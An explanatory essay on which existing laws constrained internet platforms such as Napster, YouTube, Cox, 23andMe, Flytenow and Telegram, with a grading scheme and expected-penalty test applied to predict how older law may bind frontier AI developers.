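# Which Existing Laws Constrained Internet Platforms, and What That Predicts for AI

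## What it means for an existing law to constrain a platform

A platform, such as YouTube, Facebook, Airbnb or Uber, is an online service that connects its users with each other, with sellers, or with content that other people supply. These companies entered fields that legislatures and courts had regulated for decades: copyright, defamation, taxi licensing, privacy, gambling, tax and competition. Existing law means the law in those fields, which was written without the new technology in mind. Some of it changed what the companies did. Some cost them money and changed little else, and some stopped constraining them because a legislature rewrote it or a court read it narrowly.

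Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now face a body of older law similar to the one internet platforms faced. A statute that seems to forbid something is only weak evidence that a company will refrain from it. The platforms' record provides about thirty years of evidence on when companies do refrain, but interpreting it requires some legal vocabulary and a consistent way of scoring the results.

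### The legal vocabulary

A company is directly liable when its own act breaks the law, such as when it copies a song without permission. It is secondarily liable when someone else breaks the law and the company helps or profits. Platform cases often depend on secondary liability because users are the ones who upload and sell.

US courts have developed two forms of secondary liability for copyright infringement, which the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) describes. Vicarious liability applies to a company that profits directly from an infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer. Courts have applied it to the owner of a venue where musicians performed songs unlawfully. Contributory liability applies to a company that intends the infringement. In March 2026, in *Cox Communications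 v. Sony Music Entertainment*, the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff can show this intent only if the company induced the infringement or tailored its service to it, so knowing that some customers infringe is not enough. The distinction between direct and secondary liability also applies to AI. A developer that copies books to train a model is acting for itself, but one whose customer uses the model to produce an infringing picture may face only a secondary claim, which *Cox* has made harder to win.

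Two kinds of protection can stop such claims. An immunity bars a claim regardless of what the defendant did about the harm. The best-known example is Section 230, a 1996 US statute that shields online services from most claims over content supplied by others. A safe harbour protects only defendants who take set steps. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 offers one to services that, among other things, remove infringing material when the copyright owner notifies them and have a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. EU law protects a company that hosts users' content if it does not know of illegal material or removes it once it finds out. According to Chaudhry's *AI and digital governance*, these protections aim to support economic growth and free speech, and to get services to deal with illegal content themselves.

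A company with an immunity can ignore a complaint, but a company that relies on a safe harbour loses its protection if it does so, and then faces whatever liability the ordinary law imposes. A safe harbour therefore changes conduct only as far as that liability worries the company. Two justices made this point in *Cox*, where they agreed that Cox should win but warned that with secondary liability so narrow, internet providers have little reason left to meet the 1998 Act's conditions.

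Who can bring a case matters as much as what the law forbids. A private right of action lets an injured person sue under a statute. Without one, only a public authority can enforce it. Polinsky and Shavell (2008) argue in *law, public enforcement of*, a survey of the economics of enforcement, that private suits work well when victims know who harmed them. A photographer who finds her picture on a website knows whom to sue, but a man whose face is in a database he has never heard of depends on an authority with powers to investigate.

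A plaintiff who wins can normally recover only the loss she proves, which for one photograph may be a few dollars. Statutory damages are an amount set by law for each violation, which she can recover without proving any loss. US copyright law sets them at $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The Copyright Act (reproduced by Stanford) lets the owner choose statutory damages at any time before final judgment. It also treats all the parts of a compilation as one work, which can greatly reduce a claim.

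Besides an award of money, a case can end in an injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it, or in a settlement, which is an agreement to end the case, usually for a payment. Polinsky and Shavell point out that settlements dilute deterrence, because a defendant settles only if it expects to do better than at trial, and that they leave no precedent for the next case. According to CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking*, a think-tank commentary, private contracts and out-of-court settlements resolve much of what statutes and landmark rulings might have resolved in software law.

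Lawsuits of this kind usually follow the act, whereas a prior approval requirement makes an activity unlawful until an authority permits it. *The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016) defines a permit as an agency's permission to do what a statute would otherwise prohibit. The paper distinguishes specific from general permits. Under a specific permit, the agency examines each applicant, and the activity is "prohibited until permitted". Under a general permit, the agency clears a whole category of activity in advance and companies go ahead with little or no paperwork, so the activity is "permitted until prohibited". Delay hurts the company under a specific permit, but under a general permit it hurts the authority, which has to find a reason to step in while the activity continues.

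### Judging a law by what the company did

The first step is to state the conduct that the law was meant to change, narrowly enough that someone can check whether it changed. For example, "stop collecting scans of people's faces without their consent" is specific enough, but "protect privacy" is too vague.

The next step, estimating what the company would have done without the law, is hard because nobody can observe it directly. The best evidence is usually how the same company behaved where the law did not apply or just before it took effect, or how a rival outside the law's reach behaved. If a company drops a feature that it was already about to drop for commercial reasons, that is not evidence that the law constrained it.

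We grade the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the law on a scale from 0 to 3. A hypothetical photo-sharing site that copies pictures without permission illustrates the range of grades.

| Grade | Effect of the law | The invented photo site |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No effect | Goes on copying and pays nothing |
| 1 | Cost only | Goes on copying and pays damages |
| 2 | Changed practice | Buys licences, or blocks pictures it has no licence for |
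| 3 | Activity stopped or never launched | Shuts the feature down, or never offers it |

Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera business, has a feature called *Familiar Faces* that recognises visitors and names them in alerts on the owner's phone. Ring offers it in the United States and Canada, except in Illinois, Texas, Portland (Oregon) and Quebec, "due to specific legislation". Because the company and product are the same everywhere, the effect of the laws is unusually easy to isolate. The digital-rights group EFF took the feature's absence from Illinois and Texas as a strong sign that it could not survive legal scrutiny there. Although companies sometimes find it convenient to blame a law, it is hard to think of a commercial reason for skipping only those four places. The laws there earn a 3 for this feature. A grade therefore applies to a law in a particular place at a particular date.

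A grade says little about how some other law would fare, so five facts go down beside it:

- **Who could sue.** An authority with a small staff and a million potential plaintiffs pose very different threats.
- **Who paid.** The bill may land on users, contractors or insurers. Polinsky and Shavell note that when a fine falls on an employee who cannot pay it, employer and employee together escape part of it.
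- **How much they paid**, as distinct from how much a court or regulator announced.
- **How long it took**, from the start of the conduct to the payment or the change.
- **What ways out existed**, such as an appeal, a settlement, a safe harbour, a move to another place or an amendment to the statute.

### How people misread the record

The most common mistake in judging whether a law constrained a platform is to count fines. Ireland's Data Protection Commission enforces the EU's data protection regulation against many of the large US technology companies, which have their European headquarters there. Legislators wrote that regulation with online services in mind, so it was hardly existing law for platforms, though it is for frontier AI models. As of April 2026, the commission's *Fines* page lists €4.04 billion in fines, of which about €20 million, or 0.5%, has been collected. One €17 million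 fine on Meta makes up most of the amount collected. Much of the rest came from Irish banks, universities, councils and health bodies.

Companies can delay paying because no fine is payable until a court confirms it, and an appeal halts collection. A €225 million fine that Ireland's Data Protection Commission imposed on WhatsApp in August 2021 was still under appeal more than four and a half years later. By September 2026 the commission's fines totalled about €4.5 billion, but companies had paid barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026).

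The fines had some effect. The commission told a reporter that none of them were uncollectable, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026). Meta seems to take the prospect of paying seriously, since its Irish arm has set aside €4 billion, according to the headline of The Irish Times' *Meta’s Irish arm sets aside €4bn to deal with data breach fines* (2026). Money set aside in the accounts is a cost even before anyone pays it, which supports a 1. A 2 would require evidence that Meta handles personal data differently because of the law, and the total of fines, paid or unpaid, doesn't show that.

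In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, the economist George Stigler (1974) objected that counts of inspections and settled cases gave no way of telling how much enforcement was worth having. His example was the US Federal Trade Commission, which had reported that in fiscal 1966 it inspected 12,625 plants and settled 213 cases in its policing of fur and textile labels.

Court victories can mislead in a similar way. In *Cox*, music companies sued an internet provider in 2018 over its subscribers' downloads. The provider was not a platform, but the same law applied. *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits* (Stohr) reports that in 2019 a jury found wilful infringement of more than 10,000 works and awarded $1 billion, almost $100,000 per work. An appeals court threw out the award, and in 2026 the Supreme Court threw out the remaining finding of liability. A score for copyright law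 based on the 2019 verdict would have been far too high.

A ruling against a platform can also be upheld without stopping the conduct it penalized. In June 2026 Ireland's High Court upheld TikTok's liability and a €530 million fine over its transfers of data to China. But the court told the regulator to reconsider the order suspending the transfers (Stanciuc, 2026, *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban*), so it remained open whether TikTok would have to stop them.

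A list of judgments can also understate how much laws constrain platforms, because it tends to leave out the laws that worked best. If a law keeps a service from launching, there is no lawsuit, no fine and usually no news story. Evidence of the law's effect has to come from other sources, such as support pages that list the states where a feature is unavailable.

### A simple cost test

Why would a company obey one law and treat another as an expense? Economists since Gary Becker, in 1968, have started from the expected punishment, which is the chance of punishment times its size. Stigler's example is a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction, which deters about as much as a certain loss of $100. For a law that sets damages per violation, the calculation becomes:

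**expected penalty = chance of judgment × number of violations × damages per violation**

Breaking the law pays if the gain is larger than this. The gain is the extra profit over what the company could have earned lawfully, not its whole revenue.

Suppose a company gains $50 million from 100,000 violations and faces a 30% chance of judgment. (These figures are invented.) At $750 per violation, a judgment would be $75 million and the expected penalty 30% of that, or $22.5 million, so the company can expect to profit from breaking the law. At $3,000 per violation, the judgment would be $300 million and the expected penalty $90 million, which is more than the company gains. It would break even at about $1,667 per violation.

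The other inputs matter just as much. At $750, obeying is cheaper only if the chance of judgment is above two in three, while at $3,000 the chance only has to exceed one in six. The count of violations is also open to argument. If a court decided that the 100,000 items were parts of 10,000 compilations, the $90 million would drop to $9 million.

Mistakes by courts also weaken deterrence. Polinsky and Shavell show that wrongly holding an innocent company liable reduces deterrence just as wrongly clearing a guilty one does, because a company compares its risk if it breaks the law with its risk if it obeys. If a law-abiding company still faced a 15% chance of the same $300 million judgment, its expected penalty would be $45 million. Breaking the law would then add only another $45 million, which is less than the $50 million gain. A vague law that catches careful and careless companies alike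 can therefore deter less than its damages suggest.

### What the cost test leaves out

Delay favours the company. *Cox* took about eight years from complaint to final ruling. If the invented company can earn 10% a year on its money, a $90 million penalty eight years away costs it about $42 million today. Breaking the law is then profitable again, unless the court adds enough interest to make up the difference. Eight years is also long enough for a small company to grow large and hire lobbyists.

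A company's size can weaken or strengthen deterrence. A firm with $100 million in assets cannot pay a $300 million judgment, so a 30% chance of that judgment gives it an expected loss of at most $30 million, and damages beyond its assets do not deter it further. But its owners may well consider a 30% chance of ruin worse than a $30 million bill, while the test treats the two as equivalent.

Injunctions do not fit the formula, because their cost has no fixed relation to the number of violations. An order to shut down a service ends all its earnings, including those from lawful activity. Losing a licence to operate has much the same effect, and Polinsky and Shavell class it with imprisonment as a sanction that prevents harm by removing the party from a position to cause it.

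Criminal penalties affect people whom damages don't, because a company can reimburse an executive's fine but can't serve the executive's prison sentence. Polinsky and Shavell give another reason for threatening employees with prison, even when the employer could pay any fine. An employer can punish its staff only financially, and they may have too little money for that to control their behavior.

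Discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant internal documents, can also constrain a platform. A company may settle a case it expects to win so that its emails stay private. If the documents become public, other plaintiffs and regulators can use them, so the chance of a judgment, 30% in the first case, may be much higher in the second.

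## Copyright: takedown, filtering and licensing

Copyright gives the owner of a song, film or book the exclusive right to copy, adapt, distribute and publicly perform it. Uploading a file makes a copy, so any service that lets strangers share files faces copyright problems from the start. But users make most of those copies, and the US Copyright Act has no provision on when a company is liable for its users' infringement, so judges developed the rules case by case.

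By the time the internet arrived, courts had two rules on liability for other people's copyright infringement. The law professor Ochoa (2026) traces their history in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*. Since 1971 appeals courts had held a company liable if it knew of infringing activity and encouraged it, caused it or materially contributed to it. In 1984 the Supreme Court, by five votes to four, protected Sony from the film studios over its Betamax video recorder, because people could use a recorder for many lawful purposes. File-sharing software fell under both rules, because its makers knew that people mostly used it to infringe copyright, but people could in principle use it lawfully.

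### Napster and Grokster

Napster's software, released in 1999, sent the names of the music files on a user's computer to an index on Napster's servers. Other users searched the index and downloaded songs directly from that user's computer. No music passed through Napster's servers, but the case was decided by the fact that the index was stored there. In 2001 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the copyright owners would probably win on both forms of secondary liability. Napster knew of specific infringing files and failed to act, and it could have searched its index and barred the people responsible. Unable to comply with the resulting injunction, Napster shut down before any trial, less than two years after the first lawsuit.

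Napster's successors designed their software around the ruling. Grokster spread the index across its users' computers, and a rival program, Morpheus, passed each search from machine to machine. Neither company controlled the software once people had it, so an injunction like the one against Napster would have had no effect. The Ninth Circuit accepted the design, reasoning that the Betamax rule covered the software because it had lawful uses.

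The Supreme Court reversed in 2005. It held that Betamax stops a court from inferring a guilty purpose from a product's design alone, but doesn't protect a company when other evidence shows that purpose. These companies had courted former Napster users, had not tried to develop a filter, and sold advertising that brought in more money as use of the software grew. The missing filter would not have been enough by itself. Grokster closed that November.

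The redesign had given the company about four more years. Downloading continued without it, and much of the traffic moved to BitTorrent, a protocol that needs no central company to run it. With no company like Napster left to sue, rights-holders eventually turned to the downloaders' internet providers.

### The takedown procedure

Internet companies feared liability for their users' infringements under existing copyright law, and they persuaded Congress to pass section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act in 1998. Section 512 sets out the conditions a company must meet to avoid that liability.

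The section protects four activities: carrying traffic, caching it, hosting what users post, and linking to material elsewhere. The procedure for a host such as YouTube is as follows.

1. The copyright owner finds the material and sends the host a notice. It identifies the work and states a good-faith belief that neither the owner nor the law permits the use.
2. The host promptly removes the material or blocks access to it. It does not have to decide whether the owner is right.
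3. The host tells the uploader, who can send a counter-notice disputing the claim.
4. If the owner does not then sue, the host puts the material back 10 to 14 business days after it received the counter-notice.

The host must also carry out its policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers. It does not have to search for infringing material, but it loses protection if it knows of such material and leaves it up, or if it profits directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control.

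These terms give a host good reason to remove material before checking whether it infringes. A host that ignores a valid notice risks statutory damages, but it loses almost nothing by deleting a lawful home video. The uploader's main protection is fair use, the US defence that permits some unlicensed copying, such as for criticism or news reporting. A court has held that a copyright owner must consider fair use before sending a notice. According to *Privatizing Copyright* (Tang, 2023), owners seldom do so in practice, and platforms mostly defer to them.

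*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) contains three studies that together provide the best evidence on how the procedure works. The first drew on a survey and interviews of nearly three dozen service providers and notice senders. Most of the providers still received few notices and had people read them. A second group received huge numbers of notices from automated systems and had automated its replies. A third had gone beyond the statute by adopting filters, private contracts, or direct removal powers for trusted rights-holders. Providers in the second group tended to move into the third as they received more notices, though the sample was too small to establish a trend. Providers generally described counter-notices as impractical and rare.

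The second study randomly sampled more than 108 million takedown requests that Lumen, a public archive, received over six months. Most of the requests concerned Google's web search. The sample held about 1,800 requests from 2013, according to Copyright Evidence's *Karaganis and Urban (2015)*, a catalogue entry on an earlier article from the same project. Law graduates read each one, and nearly 30% were of questionable validity. In about 4%, the targeted material did not match the work it allegedly infringed, which would mean about 4.5 million such errors in the full set. Another 15% raised doubts about whether the notice adequately identified the work or the material, and about 7% raised a question of fair use.

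For their third study, Urban and colleagues sampled requests about Google's image search, which came mostly from individuals and small businesses rather than bots. Serious questions applied to 70% of the requests. However, one person had sent 53% of them, and the researchers judged all of that person's requests likely invalid. About 36% of everyone else's requests were questionable (17 of the remaining 47 percentage points). This lower figure better reflects how ordinary senders behaved, and it is still higher than the rate for bots.

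News reports cited the second study as showing that almost 30% of all piracy notices are defective. A post on Nova Southeastern University's copyright site objected that the sample came mostly from notices to Google and could not support that claim. The objection is correct, and the study includes the same caveat. With about 1,800 requests, the sampling error on the 30% is only about two percentage points either way, but a sample of notices to Google cannot represent those sent to a small web host whose staff read every notice. The "questionable" category also includes many requests that are not plainly wrong, and more than two-thirds of the requests pointed to sites for finding torrents or files, where a faulty notice may still target infringing material. Google helped fund the research, though the researchers say that it neither directed the work nor saw the results before publication.

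The volume of takedown requests matters more than the error rate for judging how much the law constrained platforms. Rights-holders were sending nearly 600,000 requests a day, almost all to one company, which had built a system to process them. Urban and colleagues found that everyone they questioned, on both sides, regarded the safe harbours as fundamental.

### YouTube and Content ID

YouTube opened in 2005 and relied on the safe harbour while users filled the site with television clips and music videos. By one estimate, 75% to 80% of its streams contained copyrighted material. Copyright owners complained that for each video they got taken down, several more appeared. In 2007 Viacom, which owned MTV and Paramount, sued YouTube, as did a group of other copyright owners.

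The main question was how much a host must know about infringement before it loses its protection. YouTube's staff knew in general that infringing clips were on the site, but in 2012 a federal appeals court held that this was not enough. YouTube had to know of particular infringing items, because a broader rule would in effect force hosts to search for infringement, which the statute says they need not do. The court also held that being able to delete a video does not by itself amount to control over infringement, since otherwise hosts would lose their protection by obeying takedown notices. The parties settled in 2014.

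On that reading, YouTube could have done little more than answer notices, but by then it had been running a filter for five years. Content ID, launched in 2007, compares each new upload with reference files, which are copies of songs and films supplied by their owners. By 2018 it had more than 80 million of these files. When it finds a match, it does what the owner has chosen in advance. It can block the video, leave it up and report on who watches it, or leave it up, run advertisements and share the revenue with the owner. Owners choose the advertising revenue in the vast majority of cases.

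Section 512 gives copyright owners none of those options. It lets them ask for removal after a video is posted, whereas Content ID can block the video before it appears. YouTube gave owners more than the statute required.

One explanation is fear of litigation. A host that loses the safe harbour faces statutory damages, which for the 10,017 works in the *Cox* case could lawfully have totalled anywhere from about $7.5 million to $1.5 billion. A licence with a promise not to sue replaces that uncertain liability with a known price. Matthew Sag, a law professor whom Tang cites, thinks that the Viacom litigation spurred Content ID. YouTube was already negotiating with Time Warner, Disney and EMI in 2006, before the suits, which complicates this explanation a little, although the threat of a suit can influence a company before anyone files one.

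The other explanation is commercial. Google bought YouTube in 2006 and wanted to sell advertising matched to what people watched. A company that tracks what its viewers watch that closely will struggle to convince a judge that it does not know what is on its site. Licences let Google sell the advertising without having to make that argument.

The two explanations are closer than they look. YouTube shares advertising revenue with a record company only because the company has a legal right that it can sell. Without copyright, YouTube could have run the same advertisements and kept the money.

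### Private licences in place of the statute

Tang, once Facebook's lead counsel for music licensing, argues that this arrangement has largely displaced section 512 on the biggest platforms. Facebook introduced a filter called Rights Manager in 2016 and signed agreements with the major record labels, music publishers and the societies that collect performance fees. SoundCloud, where users once posted unauthorised remixes, also made deals with the music industry. Platforms that can't afford to build a filter can buy matching software from suppliers such as Audible Magic.

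The contracts are secret, so there is little evidence of their terms. Tang relies mainly on a leaked standard contract from 2018 between Facebook and independent music publishers. Facebook paid a lump sum, regardless of how often people used the songs. Publishers could have videos blocked if a songwriter objected. US copyright law gives a limited form of this power to painters and sculptors, but none to songwriters. The contract also forbade publishers to reveal that it existed. Large labels usually insist on clauses that guarantee them the best deal any comparable licensor receives, so Tang's inference that they got terms at least as good is reasonable, though unconfirmed.

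Takedown notices haven't disappeared either. In 2020 the musician Don Henley told a Senate subcommittee that Universal Music had sixty people who did nothing but file claims and notices with platforms such as YouTube and Facebook. He said they filed between 200 and 500 a week for his work and his band, the Eagles. Some of these may have relied on a contract and others on the statute. Tang's finding is safest when applied only to music and video on the largest platforms, where licences govern most cases and notices deal with the rest.

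The contracts also disadvantage users, who are not parties to them and can't read them. Tang finds that the contracts leave no room for fair use. In Santa Ana, California, police officers played Disney songs while a resident filmed them, apparently to trigger copyright filters and keep the video off social media.

### Europe's Article 17

The European Union turned much of this private practice into a legal duty. Article 17 of its 2019 copyright directive treats a large sharing platform as performing an act of its own when it gives the public access to users' uploads, so the platform needs a licence. Without one, it is directly liable unless it shows that it made best efforts to get a licence and to keep out works that owners had identified to it, and that it acted quickly on notices and tried to stop the same material from returning. Services less than three years old with annual turnover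 under €10 million have lighter duties.

Tang describes the result as compulsory private licensing and filtering, but the directive qualifies this by ruling out a general duty to monitor and protecting quotation, criticism and parody. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the article in 2022 after Poland challenged it, on the basis that a filter must be able to tell lawful uploads from unlawful ones. Still, a platform of YouTube's size probably could not show best efforts without a filter.

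Legislators wrote Article 17 specifically for platforms, so it is weak evidence of how well older law binds these companies, but it helps predict what legislators will ask for. By 2019 YouTube had run Content ID for twelve years, so it was hard to argue that filtering on that scale was impossible, and the burden of the new duty fell mainly on competitors that had no such system.

### Search engines and scanned books

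Courts allowed platforms to copy works themselves when they put the copies to a new use. A search engine has to copy pages and pictures to index them. In 2003 and 2007, the Ninth Circuit held that showing thumbnail images in search results was fair use. Courts weigh four factors in deciding fair use: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the market for it. A thumbnail helps people find a picture and is a poor substitute for the original.

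In 2004 Google began scanning whole libraries for Google Books without asking authors. Authors and publishers sued in 2005 and agreed to a $125 million settlement with Google, but a judge rejected it in 2011. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that both the scanning and the display of short snippets were fair use, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the authors' appeal in 2016. By then Google had scanned more than 20 million books.

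The law therefore only imposed a cost on the copying, which is a grade of 1. But copyright changed what readers see, which is a grade of 2. Google shows the full text of books whose copyright has expired, but only snippets of books still in copyright unless the owner agrees to more. The limited snippets also helped Google win the case.

### *Cox* and the limits of secondary liability

Internet access providers only carry traffic and have nothing to take down, so the one safe-harbour condition that matters much to them is the policy on repeat infringers. In 2013 and 2014 Cox received more than 163,000 notices about subscribers sharing music through BitTorrent. It had a 13-step policy that ran from polite requests to termination. Over those two years it cut off 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. In an earlier case, an appeals court ruled that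 Cox did not qualify for the safe harbour because it applied its policy so rarely.

The $1 billion verdict followed, then the Supreme Court's reversal in March 2026. Justice Clarence Thomas's opinion for seven justices left open two narrow routes to contributory liability. Ochoa reports that inducement requires specific acts that encourage infringement, such as Grokster's, and that a service is tailored to infringement only if it has no substantial lawful use. Cox met neither test, because it had sent warnings and suspended accounts, however half-heartedly, and internet connections have many lawful uses.

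Thomas reasoned that when Congress wants to make one party liable for another's wrong, it normally writes that into the statute, and that it didn't do so in the Copyright Act. He took the two routes to liability from the Court's precedents and noted that they match those in the patent statute. The decision thus ended a rule that appeals courts had applied for more than fifty years, under which knowledge plus a material contribution was enough for liability. Ochoa objects that the majority applied a rule about products to a service. Sony had no further dealings with buyers after selling them a recorder, but Cox dealt with the same subscribers every month and could learn which accounts kept infringing.

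Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, would have kept liability for aiding and abetting. She still thought Cox lacked the necessary intent, because a notice identifies an internet connection without showing who used it. The infringer might be anyone in the household, or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password.

The effect on access providers was immediate. On April 6, the Supreme Court vacated a $46.7 million verdict against another provider, Grande, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Record labels’ $2B+ copyright lawsuit against Verizon jointly dismissed*. Later that month, the record labels dropped suits seeking $2.6 billion from Verizon and $1.6 billion from Optimum, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Labels Drop Copyright Suits Against Verizon, Optimum After Cox Ruling* (2026). The provider RCN has since told a court that the case against it is the last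 of its kind still pending, according to Van der Sar's *RCN Urges Judge to Toss the Major Labels’ ‘Last’ Piracy Liability Lawsuit*.

Hosts gain less from *Cox*. They store files on their servers, so they can face direct liability, and *Cox* did not change vicarious liability. Neither requires intent to infringe. The safe harbour covers both, so Ochoa expects hosts to keep answering notices. *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026), by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, describes an early ruling that supports this view. A photographer alleged that Twitter, now X, had ignored more than 100 takedown notices about his pictures, and a California court let all his copyright claims proceed. The judge distinguished the case from *Cox* because Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. The court ruled before seeing any evidence, so Twitter may still win, and the ruling is hard to reconcile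 with the Supreme Court's statement that knowledge is not enough. Judges have also begun to apply *Cox* in suits over AI training.

### How far copyright constrained each kind of company

The grades differ so much between kinds of company that a single grade for copyright would mislead.

| Company and conduct | Grade | Who bore the cost | Time taken | Ways out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File-sharing companies: running a service built on infringement | 3 | The companies and their investors | Under two years for Napster, about four for Grokster | Redesign, until 2005 |
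| Large hosts: leaving unlicensed music and video up | 2 | Platforms, through licences and filters; users, through lost lawful uploads | About two years from YouTube's launch to Content ID | Safe harbour, private licence |
| Access providers: serving known repeat infringers, before March 2026 | 1 | Providers, mainly in legal costs | About 12 years from Cox's conduct to the final ruling | Appeal |
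| Access providers: the same conduct, since March 2026 | 0 | Nobody, apart from the cost of ending old cases | – | The *Cox* rule |

The 3 applies to the companies, not to file-sharing itself, which continued after they closed. Napster and Grokster had little lawful business to fall back on, so they could not survive a ruling against the infringing use.

The 2 for hosts depends on what YouTube would have done if copyright had not applied. Its treatment of defamation offers a rough comparison. Section 230 gives YouTube immunity for defamatory videos that users upload, and it has built nothing like Content ID to catch them. Part of the difference is technical, since a computer can match a song to a reference file but has no equivalent file for detecting false statements. But that doesn't explain why YouTube shares its revenue with the owners of songs, which it would have had no reason to do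 if they could not sue.

Internet access providers faced the largest verdict but changed the least. Copyright owners wanted Cox to stop serving repeat infringers, but it closed roughly one account for every 5,000 notices. One could argue for a weak 2 because Cox ran a warning system, which it probably wouldn't have set up for its own benefit.

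## Licensing, payment and criminal law

Copyright owners fought Cox for eight years over what an internet provider must know and intend before it is liable, and they lost. Regulators and prosecutors in other fields sometimes stopped online businesses within weeks, without having to settle how the internet differs from what came before it. A regulator could point to a missing permit, a card network could stop processing a seller's payments, and a prosecutor could threaten a company or its executives with criminal charges.

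### Businesses that needed permission

The genetic-testing company 23andMe sold a kit for sending in a saliva sample, and by 2013 its website offered reports on 254 diseases and conditions, including breast cancer. Under US law, a product intended for diagnosing or preventing disease is a medical device. A new kind of device goes into the strictest class by default, and nobody may sell it until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, moves it to a lower class or finds it equivalent to a device already lawfully on sale.

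23andMe had no such permission. The FDA's *Warning Letter* (2013), dated November 22, describes more than four years of attempts to get the company to comply, with over 14 meetings and hundreds of emails. 23andMe had applied for clearance of several uses in 2012 but did not answer the agency's questions. It stopped communicating with the FDA in May 2013 and launched television advertisements. The FDA ordered it to stop marketing the service immediately and threatened seizure, an injunction and fines. Stanford Law School's *The FDA Drops an Anvil on 23andMe* (2013) pointed out that distributing an unapproved device is also a federal crime.

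The FDA did not have to show that any report was wrong or had harmed anyone. Thirteen days after the order, 23andMe (2013) announced that new customers would get only ancestry information and their raw genetic data. In April 2017, 23andMe (2017) announced that the FDA had authorised reports on the risk of ten conditions. The law therefore scores 3 for those risk reports until 2017, and 2 once they returned in approved form. The delay came before the order, which the FDA issued only after 23andMe had been selling the service for more than five years.

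Customers could still get their data interpreted elsewhere. According to the article *Open Window*, the FDA accepted that people should have access to their own raw data, and a site called Promethease would match the file against published research for $5. *Consumer use and response to online third‐party raw DNA interpretation services* (Wang, Cahill and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 321 users of such sites, and 62% rated their own health as a highly important motive. One respondent learned from Promethease of a BRCA1 mutation, which raises the risk of breast cancer, and chose preventive surgery. That person may well have benefited, but the FDA had specifically warned in its letter of surgery after a false BRCA result, and the order did nothing to check the accuracy of these other sites. The researchers recruited partly through a forum for Promethease users, so the survey cannot show how many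 23andMe customers used such sites.

Flytenow, a website that opened in early 2014, let private pilots offer seats to passengers who would share the cost of a flight. US rules bar private pilots from flying for pay, with a few exceptions. One lets them split the cost of fuel, oil, airport charges and aircraft rental if the pilot pays at least an equal share and has a personal reason for the trip. Anyone who offers to carry the public for pay is a common carrier, like an airline, and needs a certificate to operate as one. Flytenow asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about its plan, and in August 2014 the FAA replied that pilots using the site would be common carriers.

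Flytenow argued in court that its pilots chose the route, could refuse any passenger and dealt only with members. Judge Pillard (2015), in *Flytenow, Inc. v. Federal Aviation Administration*, rejected these arguments for a unanimous appeals court. Shared costs still count as pay, and anyone could become a member by filling in a form. Flytenow's free-speech argument also failed, because the FAA was using the pilots' posts as evidence that they were offering a service they had no licence to provide. Flytenow's main service was helping pilots reach the public, and a pilot who offered a shared flight to the public at large was operating as an unlicensed airline. A notice on a bulletin board could still be lawful in some circumstances.

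The FAA's rules applied to the pilots, who risked penalties for using the site. Flytenow could not operate without pilots, and it shut down soon after the ruling, according to the ABA Journal's *Flight-sharing company Flytenow's appeal rejected by Supreme Court*. In Europe, private pilots may advertise cost-shared flights to the public, and a company called Wingly has run a similar service there since 2015. This comparison supports a score of 3 for the American rule.

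Congress later asked for clearer guidance, but the FAA's *Sharing Aircraft Operating Expenses in Accordance with 14 CFR § 61.113(c)* (2020) kept the old position. In one example, a pilot flies members of a running club to a race in two trips. Only the passengers on the first trip may share the cost, because the pilot has already reached the race before making the second. Lawyers in the Flytenow case said that pilots often found passengers through Facebook, Reddit and Craigslist. The Air Charter Journal's *FAA Releases Long-awaited Guidance on Permissible Sharing of Flight Expenses* interprets the guidance as also prohibiting advertisements on those sites, but many scattered posts are harder to police than one website.

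Securities law comes close to prior approval. Under a 1933 statute, a company may not sell an investment to the public before registering it with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which reviews the company's disclosures but not the quality of the investment. The messaging company Telegram relied on an exemption for private sales when it raised $1.7 billion by selling a future digital currency, the Gram, to 171 initial buyers. In October 2019, about three weeks before the deadline for delivering the Grams, the SEC (2019) announced an emergency court order that halted the offering.

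The SEC treated the buyers as underwriters, meaning middlemen who would resell to the public, so it considered the private sale and the resale a single unregistered offering. In March, Judge Castel (2020) found in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Telegram Group Inc* that the SEC would probably prove its case, and he barred Telegram from delivering the tokens. He refused to limit the order to the United States, and Telegram dropped its appeal in May, as the law firm Baker McKenzie (2020) reported.

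According to the SEC's *Telegram to Return $1.2 Billion to Investors and Pay $18.5 Million Penalty* (2020), the penalty was about 1% of the money raised, so nearly all of the law's effect came from the injunction. Investors bore part of the cost, as Telegram had offered them either 72% of their money back or the option of lending it to the company for another year. The law scores a 3 for Telegram's own launch, but outside developers took the open-source code and continued the project. Blockworks' *Telegram Users Can Now Send, Receive Crypto Following 2-year Hiatus* describes the return of cryptocurrency payments to the app.

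### Pressure on payment firms

Offshore gambling sites held licences from places such as Gibraltar and kept their staff and servers outside the United States, where American regulators could hardly reach them. But they needed American banks and card networks to collect their customers' money. The Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act of 2006 made it a crime for a gambling business to accept payments for bets that were unlawful under older federal or state law. It also required regulators to write rules making payment firms block those payments.

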